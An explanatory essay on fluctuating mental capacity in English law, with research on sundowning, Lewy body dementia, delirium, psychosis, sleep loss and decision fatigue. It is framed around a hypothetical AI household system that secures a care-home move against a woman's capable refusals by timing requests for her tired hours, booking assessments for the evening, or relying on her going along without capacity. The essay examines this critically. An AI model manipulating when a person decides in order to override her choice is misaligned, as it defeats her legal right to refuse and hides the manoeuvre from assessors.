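# Fluctuating decision-making capacity and the timing of decisions by AI systems

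## What decision-making capacity is and why the moment of asking matters

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice, at the time the decision is needed. An adult who has this ability may accept or refuse surgery, a care package or a new home, even if everyone around her thinks the choice is bad. If she lacks it, other people decide for her. Most people keep their capacity for most decisions, but dementia, delirium, exhaustion, pain, distress and intoxication can remove it for some hours. Lawyers and clinicians say that a person has fluctuating capacity when she has capacity for a decision at some times and lacks it at others.

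When a person's capacity fluctuates, the time at which someone asks her a question can determine the answer. Relatives, nurses and social workers have always had some control over that timing. An AI system that ran her household, kept her diary and talked with her through the day would have far more. If it also acted on its own estimate of what was good for her, it could get the result it favoured by choosing when to ask, without telling her anything untrue.

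### The test and the presumption

A single statute, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, governs decision-making capacity in England and Wales. Section 3, reproduced in Mental Health Law Online's *MCA 2005 s3*, lists four things a person must be able to do: understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision by speech, signing or any other means. Being unable to do one of them is enough for a person to lack capacity if, as section 2 requires, the inability comes from a permanent or temporary impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Lawyers call the test functional because it depends on what the person can do when making a particular decision. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself establish incapacity, and section 2 rules out inferring incapacity merely from someone's age, appearance or condition.

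The relevant information is usually practical. For decisions about care, Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Capacity for Care Providers*, point to what the person needs support with, what kind of support, who would provide it and what would happen without it.

Clinicians in the United States and elsewhere often use a different list of four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Reasoning corresponds roughly to weighing, but appreciation (grasping that the information applies to oneself) is not a separate item in the English list. Northern Ireland's statute does include "appreciate", though the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) describes the Northern Irish and English tests as materially the same.

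Capacity in this sense is specific to a decision and a time. Section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* refers to "the material time", which the official explanatory notes tie to the time when a decision has to be made, as opposed to "any theoretical ability to make decisions generally". A person can therefore have capacity to decide who visits her but not whether to sell her house. She can also lack capacity to decide about the house at six in the evening and have it at ten the next morning. Under the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences' *Medical-ethical guidelines* (2019), doctors in Switzerland may likewise ascribe incapacity only for a specific decision at a particular time, and must reassess when there is evidence that the patient's condition has changed.

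Under section 1 of the Act, a person is presumed to have capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it, so the burden of proof lies on whoever claims that she does. Others may treat her as unable to decide only after all practicable steps to help her have failed. An unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity. For example, a woman who would rather risk a fall in her own home than live safely among strangers may be choosing badly, but the choice is still hers under the Act.

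Ruck Keene and colleagues warn care homes against relying on the presumption of capacity where there is good cause for concern. They say that good staff consider capacity informally all the time, but that a formal determination must be recorded when a significant decision is pending and there is a reasonable basis for doubt. One of their examples is a refusal of personal care that could seriously affect the person's health.

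### Three positions at any moment

*Fluctuating Capacity in Context* (Scott and Ruck Keene, 2021) addresses what a professional may do when a person's capacity comes and goes by dividing the possibilities at any given moment into three.

If the person lacks capacity, a professional who reasonably believes so, and who is acting in her best interests, may generally go ahead under section 5 of the Act. Her own decision is then replaced by a best-interests decision, which others make according to what they judge best for her. A valid advance refusal of the treatment, or a contrary decision by someone with legal authority to decide for her, would prevent the professional from going ahead.

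If she has capacity and consents, her consent is the authority, and nobody has to show that the plan is good for her.

If she has capacity and refuses, the professional has to stop unless a special regime applies, such as compulsory treatment under mental health law. Carrying on would interfere with her bodily integrity and could expose the professional to civil and criminal liability.

So a capable refusal is the only one of the three that blocks the plan. Anyone who wants the plan to go ahead can get around that refusal by finding a moment when she would agree or one when she cannot decide.

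Scott and Ruck Keene worry about two mistakes in judging a person's capacity. A professional may wrongly think she has capacity, respect a refusal that should not have counted, and leave her to serious harm or death. Or the professional may wrongly think she lacks capacity and override a valid refusal. But when her capacity fluctuates, the choice of when to ask her can decide the outcome even if everyone judges her capacity correctly at that moment.

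### A hypothetical case

The following case is hypothetical. A woman with dementia lives at home. Every morning, when the subject of moving to a care home comes up, she refuses. At that time of day she can explain her decision. She knows that she has fallen twice and what the home would offer, and she prefers to stay where she is. By early evening she is confused and loses the thread of a conversation. The AI system that looks after her reminds her to take her medicines, keeps her diary, books her visitors and arranges any conversation about her future. The system's assessment is that the move would be good for her, and that may well be right.

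Suppose a woman whose capacity varies over the day is asked at different times whether she will move into a care home, and the facts about the home stay the same. At ten in the morning she is capable and refuses, so nobody may move her. At five in the afternoon she may still be capable but tired, and she might say yes. At half past six she would probably fail an assessment, and others could then decide for her. How likely each result is depends on how sharply her capacity varies.

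In an emergency such as a burst appendix, the decision has to be made at once. A move to a care home usually has no such deadline, so somebody has to choose the material time. In this household the system keeps the diary, which gives it a share in a decision that the law gives to the woman or, when she cannot make it, to people who must justify what they do by her best interests.

Showing that she would be better off is not enough to defend the system, because best interests apply under the Act only once a person lacks capacity. If a good enough estimate of her welfare could override her refusal at ten in the morning, no capable person's refusal would carry much weight. Waiting until six to apply the same estimate bypasses her refusal without addressing it.

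### Timed requests

A timed request is a request for agreement made at a moment chosen because the person is then less able to refuse or to think it through. The reason for choosing the moment matters because any hour may favour one answer a little. A daughter who brings up the care home with her parent at five o'clock because she has just finished work is not making a timed request, even if her parent agrees out of tiredness.

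The method works because the law sets a threshold for abilities that vary by degree. According to the Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences, capacity requires a yes-or-no judgement, while the underlying abilities can be temporarily or lastingly impaired. The woman may meet the threshold by a much smaller margin at five o'clock than at ten, but the legal result doesn't reflect that margin, so a tired yes counts as consent just as a considered one does.

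Suppose the system brings up the move at five and describes the home accurately, and she agrees just to end the discussion. Because she counts as capable, the protections for people who lack capacity don't apply. No one has to make a best-interests decision, look for a less restrictive arrangement or involve an independent advocate. East Sussex County Council's *Factsheet* on the Act explains that an advocate must take part when a person lacks capacity, has no family, friends or legal representative, and faces more than eight weeks in a care home.

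The move would get some scrutiny. Ruck Keene and colleagues expect care homes to consider capacity on admission and to assess it formally if there is doubt, which a diagnosis of dementia could well raise. But an assessor who finds that she could make the decision has confirmed her consent, and has no particular reason to ask why the conversation took place at five. Her best protection is that she can change her mind the next morning, but this protects her less if the system has already given notice on her flat.

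### Timed assessments

A capacity assessment tests whether a person can make a particular decision at a particular time. A timed assessment is one carried out at a moment chosen because the person is more likely to fail it then.

In the hypothetical case, the system books a social worker to see the woman at half past six. The social worker is honest and competent, explains the options patiently, and finds that the woman cannot remember them long enough to compare them. That finding is correct for half past six. Her refusal is still evidence of what she wants, but it is no longer binding. The system's estimate of her welfare, which could not override her refusal in the morning, now directly affects what happens next.

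A request timed for when she is tired obtains her agreement but leaves her legally able to decide, whereas an assessment timed that way removes the legal effect of her refusal. The two therefore need different safeguards. A second conversation the next morning may undo a tired yes, but a finding of incapacity brings in other decision-makers and in practice often outlasts the moment it describes. The duty to take all practicable steps to help her decide includes choosing a good time, so it should keep the assessment out of the evening, but it does little for her if nobody asks how the appointment came to be scheduled then.

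She cannot protect herself simply by declining to take part. According to Ruck Keene and colleagues, assessors can still determine a person's capacity from observation, care records and the views of those who know the person well. In this household, the system would have written most of those records. When Ruck Keene and colleagues wrote in May 2026, it was an open legal question whether a person must have capacity to decide about undergoing an assessment. A ruling was expected from the Court of Protection, which hears such cases in England and Wales.

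Rules about biased assessors do not fully cover this problem either. The Swiss Academy of Medical Sciences tells clinicians not to conduct the assessment if personal values or conflicts of interest make them substantially partial. The social worker in the example has no such partiality. The AI system does have a preferred outcome, but it only arranges the visit.

### Going along without capacity

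In a third case, the system tells the woman at half past six that a car is waiting, and she puts on her coat. Nobody has assessed her capacity, but she lacks it, so her going along is not consent. Scott and Ruck Keene mention this kind of assent in a footnote and leave it aside as raising other issues. Legally, the move needs a best-interests justification, but because no one is objecting, people may not think to ask for one.

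Since June 2026, such compliance has carried more weight in a related question, whether a person's living arrangements deprive her of liberty under article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights and so entitle her to independent checks. The UK Supreme Court overruled *Cheshire West*, a 2014 decision usually read as treating anyone without capacity to decide on her living arrangements as unable to consent to confinement. A person without that capacity can now give "valid consent" for this purpose if she has a basic awareness of her living arrangements, enough to know and communicate whether she is happy with them.

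The consent can even be tacit. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, note that tacit consent may cover someone in a secure care home who in fact understands her situation and does not object despite a realistic opportunity to do so. Her compliance is weaker evidence of consent if she is under sedation that could suppress objections, and nobody should infer consent if there is serious doubt about her attitude. Three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026).

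Within two weeks, the Department of Health and Social Care (2026) issued guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty*, warning that compliance does not automatically amount to consent. It told care staff to refer people to the local authority or the Court of Protection if they fluctuate between appearing content and appearing to object. A woman who objects every morning and goes along every evening fits that description, but staff who assess her only in the evening would not see her object.

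## How much capacity varies in dementia, delirium and mental illness

The woman in the hypothetical case is clear in the morning and confused by early evening. Clinicians call this pattern sundowning, in which some people with dementia become more confused or agitated in the late afternoon, evening or night. Other illnesses change people's abilities irregularly, or over weeks. Researchers have measured all of these changes, but mostly by counting outbursts, timing reactions and questioning carers, and none of these methods directly shows whether someone can make a decision.

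### Sundowning

*Sundowning Syndrome in Dementia* (Reimus and Siemiński, 2025) reports that no international classification of diseases lists sundowning and no scientific society has set criteria for diagnosing it. Authors often count agitation, aggression, anxiety, wandering, disorientation, hallucinations and delusions among the symptoms. Only some add a decline in memory or other thinking abilities, which would bear most directly on capacity. Most authors place sundowning in the late afternoon or evening, but some include the whole night.

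Estimates of how many people with dementia have sundowning range from about 2 per cent to 66 per cent. Part of this range probably comes from differing definitions. One team counted only agitation that recurred in the evenings, while another asked about several kinds of behavioural problem and diagnosed sundowning if they appeared between 3 p.m. and midnight. The samples differ too. Among the studies that Reimus and Siemiński review, the figure was 14.3 per cent of 70 hospital patients in Brazil, 21.2 per cent of 184 Italians with Alzheimer's disease, and over 40 per cent in an older study that relied on data from patients and families. A 2022 review that pooled several studies found 48.9 per cent. Several teams found that people who sundown have more severe dementia, so a study in nursing homes is likely to find more sundowning than a study of people living at home.

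Most definitions also reflect the carer's point of view. Wandering and aggression count as symptoms, but the patient's own fear or sense of being lost usually does not. Some researchers doubt that sundowning is a separate syndrome. They argue that people with dementia have the same symptoms at other hours, and that carers single out the evening ones because they are harder to cope with then. A study of internet searches gives this some support. Searches about sundowning rose after weekends, which Reimus and Siemiński put down to families having less professional help on those days. Searches also rose in winter, which fits better with an effect of light.

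The usual biological explanation is damage to the body clock. Alzheimer's disease destroys cells in the suprachiasmatic nucleus, the small brain region that sets the daily rhythm, and patients produce less melatonin, the hormone that prepares the body for sleep. Their activity then stays at much the same level through the day and into the night. In *Behavioral and brain-wide neural signatures of sundowning in Alzheimer's disease*, an April 2026 preprint, Jin, Fu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in mice with an engineered form of the disease. Old mice with the disease moved more than healthy ones and explored abnormally in the last two hours of their active period, but mostly behaved normally in the first two. One group of their clock cells had also lost its usual difference in activity between those times. The team then analysed 1,311 human brain scans and found that connections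 within one brain network varied with both the time of day and the person's cognitive status. These were resting scans, which don't measure how well someone weighs a decision.

Doctors suggested in the 1940s that light matters, because they thought patients became disoriented when they could no longer see their surroundings clearly. Guu, Aarsland and ffytche (2022), in *Light, sleep‐wake rhythm, and behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia*, found nine studies of ambient light in care homes, none of them randomised. In a German home, residents were more restless at night when days were short or cloudy. In six Scottish homes, residents got 46 minutes of bright light in summer and three in winter, but their sleep did not differ significantly between the seasons. It is also unclear whether poor light does harm by upsetting the body clock or by making it harder to see.

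Pain, a frequent need to urinate, depression and medicines can also disturb people with dementia in the evening. So can restless legs syndrome, which affects about a fifth of them and which they may be unable to describe. Staff who notice only the agitation may give a sedative that makes the syndrome worse. Reimus and Siemiński suggest that people who do little all day are not tired enough to sleep at night, although sleep lost to restless legs also raises the risk of evening disturbance. Several of these causes are treatable. If pain confuses a woman at six in the evening, treating it may help her to decide as much as moving the conversation to the morning would.

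### Incidents on two English wards

*Gross Bimodal Diurnality in Dementia Behavioural Symptoms in an Inpatient Setting* (Anderson, Hamza and colleagues, 2022) provides a small test of the belief that evenings are always worst in dementia. The researchers were studying whether temperature affected patients' behaviour, so they had to allow for the time of day. They used 16 months of routine records from two wards of a dementia unit in the north of England, where patients had moderate or severe dementia. Staff had logged 99 incidents of aggression or violence in the wards' corridors and day rooms.

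Incidents peaked around lunchtime and again in the evening. There were relatively few in the late afternoon, when sundowning is supposed to begin. A further analysis, which controlled for temperature, showed no coherent trend by time of day. Anderson and colleagues think their data suggest that social interaction matters more than the hour, which would explain a peak at lunchtime, when patients are likely to be together.

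This is modest evidence against the belief. Evening was still one of the two peaks, and at about six incidents a month (99 in 16 months), a few patients could have produced many of them. The count also depends on who is in the room. It misses patients who sit quietly but cannot follow a sentence, and a patient who hits someone at lunch might still be able to explain an hour later where she wants to live. The incidents therefore don't show when people decide well, but they are a reason not to assume, from the diagnosis alone, that a particular person is at her worst at dusk.

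### Dementia with Lewy bodies

Dementia with Lewy bodies is a common form of dementia in which clumps of protein build up in nerve cells. *Diagnosis and management of dementia with Lewy bodies* (McKeith, Boeve and colleagues, 2017) lists fluctuation as one of the four core clinical features used to diagnose it, along with visual hallucinations, a sleep disorder in which people act out their dreams, and movement symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease. A person's attention and alertness rise and fall spontaneously, so she may stare into space or talk incoherently and then recover. At the extreme, she may stop responding for a while, and doctors find these episodes hard to tell from a faint.

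Matterson, Wilson-Menzfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the nature and impact of cognitive fluctuations and sleep disturbances*, state that up to 90 per cent of patients fluctuate. They interviewed seven people whose husbands or wives had the disease. One described a husband who was lucid all of one day and confused for most of another. Another reported episodes that might last a few minutes and happened perhaps five to seven times a day. A third had a husband who could be all right in the morning and confused in the afternoon, which sounds much like sundowning. The team found no common pattern, and the carers said they did not know what to expect on a given day. Some blamed a bad night's sleep, but not consistently.

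*Attention and fluctuating attention in patients with dementia* reports that fluctuation is also common in moderate to severe Alzheimer's disease. *Fluctuations in attention* reports similar fluctuation in people with dementia from Parkinson's disease, but none in people who have Parkinson's without dementia. In *Fluctuating cognition in dementia with Lewy bodies and Alzheimer's disease*, Bradshaw, Saling and colleagues (2004) interviewed carers of 25 patients in the early stages and concluded that the fluctuations in the two diseases differ in kind. McKeith and colleagues warn that asking carers directly about fluctuations may fail to separate the two diseases, whereas asking about daytime drowsiness, lethargy, staring and disorganised speech does separate them.

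Researchers measure fluctuation by asking someone who knows the patient or by testing the patient repeatedly. In the Clinician Assessment of Fluctuation, a clinician scores how often episodes occurred over the past month and how long they lasted, then multiplies the two scores. The One Day Fluctuation Assessment Scale covers only the previous day. The repeated tests are simple computer tasks in which the patient presses a button when a letter appears, or presses left or right to match an arrow. Researchers can then calculate the average reaction time from dozens of responses, and how much reaction times vary from one response to the next.

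*Quantification and characterisation of fluctuating cognition in dementia with Lewy bodies* (Walker, Ayre and colleagues, 2000) measured variation in attention and slow brain waves over 90 seconds, an hour and a week in 15 people with Lewy body dementia, 15 with Alzheimer's disease and 10 healthy older people. The Lewy body group varied more than either of the other groups on all three time scales, and people with more variable results tended to have higher clinical ratings of fluctuation.

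Later work complicates this. Elder, Colloby and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying test-retest reliability of repeated objective attentional measures in Lewy body dementia*, tested 36 patients at the start of a study and then daily for five days. The patients took 889 milliseconds on average to respond to a letter, against 340 for healthy people, and the spread of their reaction times was 64 per cent of the average, against 21 per cent. Although a patient's attention could vary widely from second to second, her average over a session changed little from one day to the next. Elder and colleagues had expected large daily differences. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated measurements, average reaction times on the three tasks scored between 0.92 and 0.97.

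The carers' ratings were much less steady. Over the same days, the monthly scale scored 0.22 and the daily scale 0.54. A low score is reasonable for the daily scale, since each rating covers a different day, but odd for the monthly scale, since two ratings made five days apart cover mostly the same weeks. The low monthly score suggests that much of the difference came from the rating itself. Oddly, the monthly scale scored higher over twelve weeks, at 0.82.

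Elder and colleagues tested patients at the same time of day wherever possible. That is good practice in a drug trial, but a patient who was clear-headed every morning and confused every evening would have looked stable.

Reaction-time tests and fluctuation scales can also identify different people as fluctuating most. *Structural correlates of attention dysfunction in Lewy body dementia and Alzheimer's disease* (Schumacher, Cromarty and colleagues, 2019) compared 39 people with Lewy body dementia, 28 with Alzheimer's disease and 22 healthy people on an attention test. Leaving aside the slowest responses, the typical reaction time was 931 milliseconds in Lewy body dementia and 749 in Alzheimer's disease, and it varied more in Lewy body dementia. But within the Lewy body group, no measure of reaction time correlated significantly with any fluctuation scale. Extremely slow responses, which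 the team had expected to reflect lapses of attention, were about as marked in Alzheimer's disease as in Lewy body dementia.

This need not contradict Walker and colleagues, who studied a mixed group. If they calculated their correlation across everyone, it could exist only because Lewy body patients score higher on both measures than healthy people. It might then be weak evidence of which Lewy body patients fluctuate most.

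The methods also measure changes over different timescales. A carer notices a blank afternoon, while a reaction-time test picks up lapses of a second or two during a short session. The tests miss some of the worst moments because patients may be unable to do them during a confused spell. Schumacher and colleagues excluded nine Lewy body patients and five with Alzheimer's disease whose performance was too poor to analyse.

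### Delirium

Delirium is a disturbance of attention and awareness that develops over hours or days, usually with a physical cause such as an infection, an operation or a drug. Its severity typically changes within a day, so a patient can have lucid spells, when she talks sensibly and recognises her family, between periods when she cannot follow a question. Courts have long dealt with wills made during lucid spells.

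Sensible conversation in a lucid spell is weaker evidence of capacity than it may seem. A patient may chat easily and still be unable to hold the risks of an operation in mind long enough to compare them. Her lucidity in the morning is also weak evidence that she will have capacity in the afternoon, so anyone who wants her to decide when she is most capable has to check her capacity at the time. Someone who wants a decision from her when she is least capable may only have to wait until her condition worsens.

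Delirium and dementia overlap, which makes a confused spell hard to interpret. McKeith and colleagues describe the fluctuations of Lewy body dementia as typically "delirium-like", and they warn that these patients are prone to delirium itself when they have another illness. If a patient is confused at six in the evening, when she is usually clear, her usual pattern might be getting worse or she might be showing the first sign of an infection. The distinction matters for timing because delirium often clears once doctors treat its cause, so she may be able to make the decision herself if it can wait some days. With dementia, she may lose her remaining ability during a long delay.

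### Recovery after psychiatric admission

In severe mental illness, capacity can be absent for weeks and then return. Researchers have come closest to tracking capacity itself in this group, because they reassessed the same patients' ability to make a treatment decision.

Owen, Chis Ster and colleagues (2010), in *Regaining mental capacity for treatment decisions following psychiatric admission*, followed 115 patients who lacked capacity to decide about their treatment when they entered a psychiatric hospital. The team interviewed 94 of them again about a month later, and 35 (37 per cent) had regained capacity. The odds of still lacking capacity were about 3.6 times as high for people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder as for people with mania, and about 5.4 times as high as for people with depression. With so few patients, the true ratio for the comparison with mania could plausibly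 lie anywhere between 1.1 and 11.6. The team also found some evidence that growing insight into one's illness is a poorer sign of returning capacity in depression than in schizophrenia or mania.

Fernandez, Kennedy and Kennedy (2017), in *The recovery of factors associated with decision-making capacity in individuals with psychosis*, assessed patients three times at a hospital in Dublin. Of the 56 who completed the study, the treating consultants judged that 21 (37.5 per cent) lacked capacity to consent to treatment on admission. The number fell to 10 (17.9 per cent) after six weeks and 3 (5.4 per cent) after twelve.

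A researcher separately scored the patients with the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a structured interview based on the clinicians' list of four abilities. The consultants gave their opinions without seeing these scores. The average total rose from 7.6 out of 20 to 14.4 and then 18.2, but the four abilities did not recover together. At six weeks, patients scored 1.8 out of 2 for expressing a choice but only 2.5 out of 4 for appreciating that the information applied to them. A patient partway through recovery may therefore give a clear yes or no before she can fully relate the facts to her own situation, and someone in a hurry could easily take that answer as a decision.

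The figures exclude 23 people who withdrew from the study after leaving hospital. These people might have been healthier than the other patients, or they might have stopped treatment, so their absence could bias the result in either direction. Because every patient received treatment, the study also cannot show how much capacity would have returned with time alone.

### Cycles, swings and episodes

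These conditions give different opportunities to anyone who controls when a person is asked to decide. If the person's capacity follows a reliable daily cycle, someone who knows the cycle can choose the hour that suits their purpose days ahead, whether they are acting in the person's interest or against it.

Unpredictable swings in capacity, as in Lewy body dementia and delirium, do not allow this kind of planning. A social worker who visits once a month sees the patient in whatever state she is in that day. Someone who is with her all day can still wait for a bad spell and act during it, and sensors that detect sundowning might in future let a machine do something similar. A spell of a few minutes may be too short for a formal assessment but long enough to get the patient's agreement.

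During an episode of mania or psychosis, the choice of which week to ask for a decision matters more than the choice of hour. A patient could easily give different answers on the day of admission and six weeks later. Waiting is also more harmful here, because the patient may need treatment to recover at all.

A person can show more than one of these patterns, such as a daily cycle along with good and bad days. *Testing the EQ-HWB-9 with seven-day versus today recall periods in dementia* describes carers who rated the health of 74 people with dementia each day for about two weeks. In 41 per cent of 908 ratings, the carer thought the person's health was better or worse than the day before, though usually only somewhat. Health is much broader than capacity, but these ratings suggest that one good morning is weak evidence that the next morning will be good too.

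### Measured cognition and measured capacity

None of these studies assessed the same person's capacity for the same decision at different hours of the day. Fernandez and colleagues came closest, but they left six weeks between visits and excluded people with dementia or delirium. The dementia studies with shorter intervals measured aggression, attention, general cognition or health. We therefore can't tell from these studies how many people with dementia would pass a capacity assessment in the morning and fail it in the evening.

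Practitioners report such changes. In *Healthcare decision-making capacity in old age*, a health professional recalls a patient who barely spoke and could not decide at one appointment, but asked questions and could decide at another. Dementia researchers surveyed for *Determining capacity of people with dementia to take part in research* also worried about these changes, and one feared excluding people who might have been able to consent shortly afterwards.

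Impaired attention could also plausibly reduce capacity. In *Decision-making capacity for treatment in psychiatric and medical in-patients*, Owen, Szmukler and colleagues (2013) expected impaired attention or memory to affect understanding most. A woman who drifts off while someone explains the fees and routines of a care home cannot weigh what she missed. If attention and memory vary over the day, capacity probably does too, at least for people close to the threshold.

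Reaction times and memory test scores do not show how much a person's decision-making capacity varies. *Considerations for legal, ethical, and effective practice in dementia research* warns that standard cognitive tests are not enough to determine capacity, which also depends on the person's surroundings and on the decision. A woman who has said for years that she wants to stay at home, and can still explain why, may remain able to make that choice despite a large drop in attention, while a small drop may leave her unable to decide whether to sell the house to pay for care. An assessor can make up for brief lapses by repeating the explanation, but this helps little if she stays confused for the whole evening.

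Two capacity assessments with different results would not be enough to show that the woman's capacity had changed. *Complex and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials* points out that there is no gold standard for assessing capacity, in clinics or in research. If she passed at ten in the morning and failed at six in the evening, the second assessor may have been stricter or explained things less well. For patients whose attention and memory fluctuate, *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* recommends going through the consent process at two or more different times. To measure the effect of time of day, researchers would have to repeat the morning and evening assessments over several days, with the same decision and with assessors who did not know the earlier results. They would also have to vary which session came first, because hearing the information twice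 may itself help.

Until someone does this, general findings justify caution about evening assessments but can't predict any one person's result. For the woman in the hypothetical case, a record of how well she handles this particular decision at different hours would be useful evidence, and the AI system is in the best position to collect it.

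## How tiredness, pain, distress and intoxication affect decisions

People without dementia, delirium or mental illness also decide better at some times than at others. Someone who has slept badly, or who is in pain, frightened or drunk, may take in less, think less about the consequences, or just want the conversation to end. Such states can remove capacity altogether. In *Re MB* (1997), a woman agreed to a caesarean section but panicked at the needle, and the Court of Appeal in England held that her fear had temporarily left her unable to decide. The judges said that shock, fatigue, pain or drugs could do the same, but only if severe enough to take away the ability to decide.

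Most people who are tired or in pain still have the capacity to make decisions. Timing a request for when they are in that state works only if it still makes them more likely to agree. There is good experimental evidence that losing a night's sleep does this, but the best-known claims about ordinary tiredness have held up much less well.

### Lost sleep

In *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues tested whether tired people are more likely to sign a false statement. They repeatedly told 88 Michigan State University students not to press the Escape key while working on a computer, because doing so could destroy study data. About a week later, the students spent a night in the laboratory, where half slept for eight hours and half stayed awake. In the morning, each student read a statement about their time in the study, which falsely claimed that they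 had pressed the key during the first visit. The researchers asked the students to type their names under the statement to confirm that it was accurate.

Of the 44 rested students, 8 (18 per cent) signed at the first request, compared with 22 of the 44 who had not slept (50 per cent). The odds of signing were 4.5 times as high for the sleepless students, though with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.7 and 11.8. The researchers then showed the statement again to those who had refused, which raised the totals to 39 per cent of the rested students and 68 per cent of the sleepless ones. Repeating the request worked on rested students too, but fewer of them had signed after two requests than sleepless students after one.

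Only two students, one in each group, failed a check that they understood what they were reading, and leaving them out did not change the results. An assessor who checked only for understanding would have passed almost all the sleepless students, including most of those who signed. A full capacity assessment also covers whether a person can weigh information, and Frenda and colleagues think lack of sleep makes people worse at foreseeing consequences, holding back impulses and resisting suggestion. A thorough assessor might therefore have noticed a problem in some students, but the experiment did not test this.

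Lack of sleep had a larger effect on students who, in the first session, had fallen for more of the tempting wrong answers in a set of puzzles. Students who rated themselves in the top two of seven levels of sleepiness were also much more likely to sign. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, point out that people have limited insight into how badly sleep loss affects them. The two findings are compatible, because a woman may correctly report that she is very sleepy, which would warn someone else to wait, and still believe that she is thinking as well as usual.

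It is unclear how far the result applies to decisions about care or treatment. The students did not know the consequences of signing, and they were confirming a claim about the past, whereas a woman who agrees to enter a care home is accepting a large change in her future. The students had also missed a whole night's sleep, so they were much more tired than people are on a normal evening. Krizan and Curran call the experimental evidence on confessions preliminary and say that researchers have not yet established how tired someone must be before the risk rises.

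They suggest two ways in which tiredness could produce a false confession. A suspect may give in because it is the quickest way to get some rest, or may become confused enough to believe the accusation. A tired person asked for consent could easily give in for the same reason, since saying yes often ends the discussion. The confusion resembles an effect of milder sleep loss reported in *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016). Adolescents who had only five hours a night to sleep for a week were more likely than rested ones to work misleading information into their memory of an event. A tired person might likewise misremember what she said about a care home last week if someone gives her a slanted account of that conversation.

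### Tiredness from making decisions

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row wears people out, so that their later decisions get worse or drift towards the easiest option. The most famous evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, and returned to about 65 per cent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that mentally tired judges find it simpler to leave things as they are, which means refusing parole, but the study did not measure tiredness directly.

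Danziger and colleagues' conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, questioned this after examining another 227 decisions and interviewing lawyers, a parole judge and others involved. They argued that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole anyway, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline in approvals remained after accounting for legal representation, but they did not report whether it became smaller.

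Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that a judge who never tires could produce much the same pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge wants to stop at a certain time and can roughly guess how long the next case will take, she will leave longer cases until after the break, and more of those will be favourable. In Glöckner's simulation, only 12 per cent of favourable cases would fit into the last five minutes of a session, against 46 per cent of unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings therefore dropped steeply towards the break, although the simulated judge decided every case correctly. If the judge could not guess the length of a case, there was still a smaller drop of about 15 per cent when Glöckner left out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as the original analysis had done.

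The original effect is also suspiciously large. Glöckner calculates it at nearly two standard deviations. By comparison, when 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion on 2,142 people, they found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to tell apart from zero. Nautilus' *Impossibly hungry judges* argues that psychologists should dismiss the parole finding because no psychological mechanism could produce such a large effect.

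*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, a working paper by Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), analysed 804 newly collected rulings from the same setting. The chance of parole again fell as a judge got further from the last break, this time from 60 per cent to about 30 per cent. The pattern did not seem to depend on whether a lawyer was present, and the team found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. These results make a real effect of case order more plausible, at about half the original size. But two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, and the team leaves open whether tiredness, hunger, mood or something else is responsible.

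The most careful test of decision fatigue outside the courts found no evidence of it. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 231,076 calls to 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that, if decision fatigue is real, tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for a given type of complaint and would choose higher urgency ratings to be safe.

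The main comparison used calls from the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue, so neither got harder cases. The two groups' ratings hardly differed, and neither did ratings given just before and just after a break. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. These tests used far fewer calls than the study's total, at most 9,648 for the shift comparison and 3,794 for the break comparison, but that was enough to make a large effect unlikely.

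The same data also show how easily someone could mistake another change for decision fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this rise is more likely to come from a change in the calls, for instance because ordinary clinics have closed, than from growing tiredness. Comparing a person's morning and evening answers would raise the same problem if different questions tend to come up at different hours.

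Decision fatigue remains a popular idea. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (2026) covers 23 articles, 13 of them from healthcare. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (2026) cites the parole study, along with reports that doctors prescribe more antibiotics and opioids later in their shifts. In most such studies, researchers search existing records for a pattern without having fixed the analysis beforehand, which leaves them a lot of freedom to find one and explain it afterwards.

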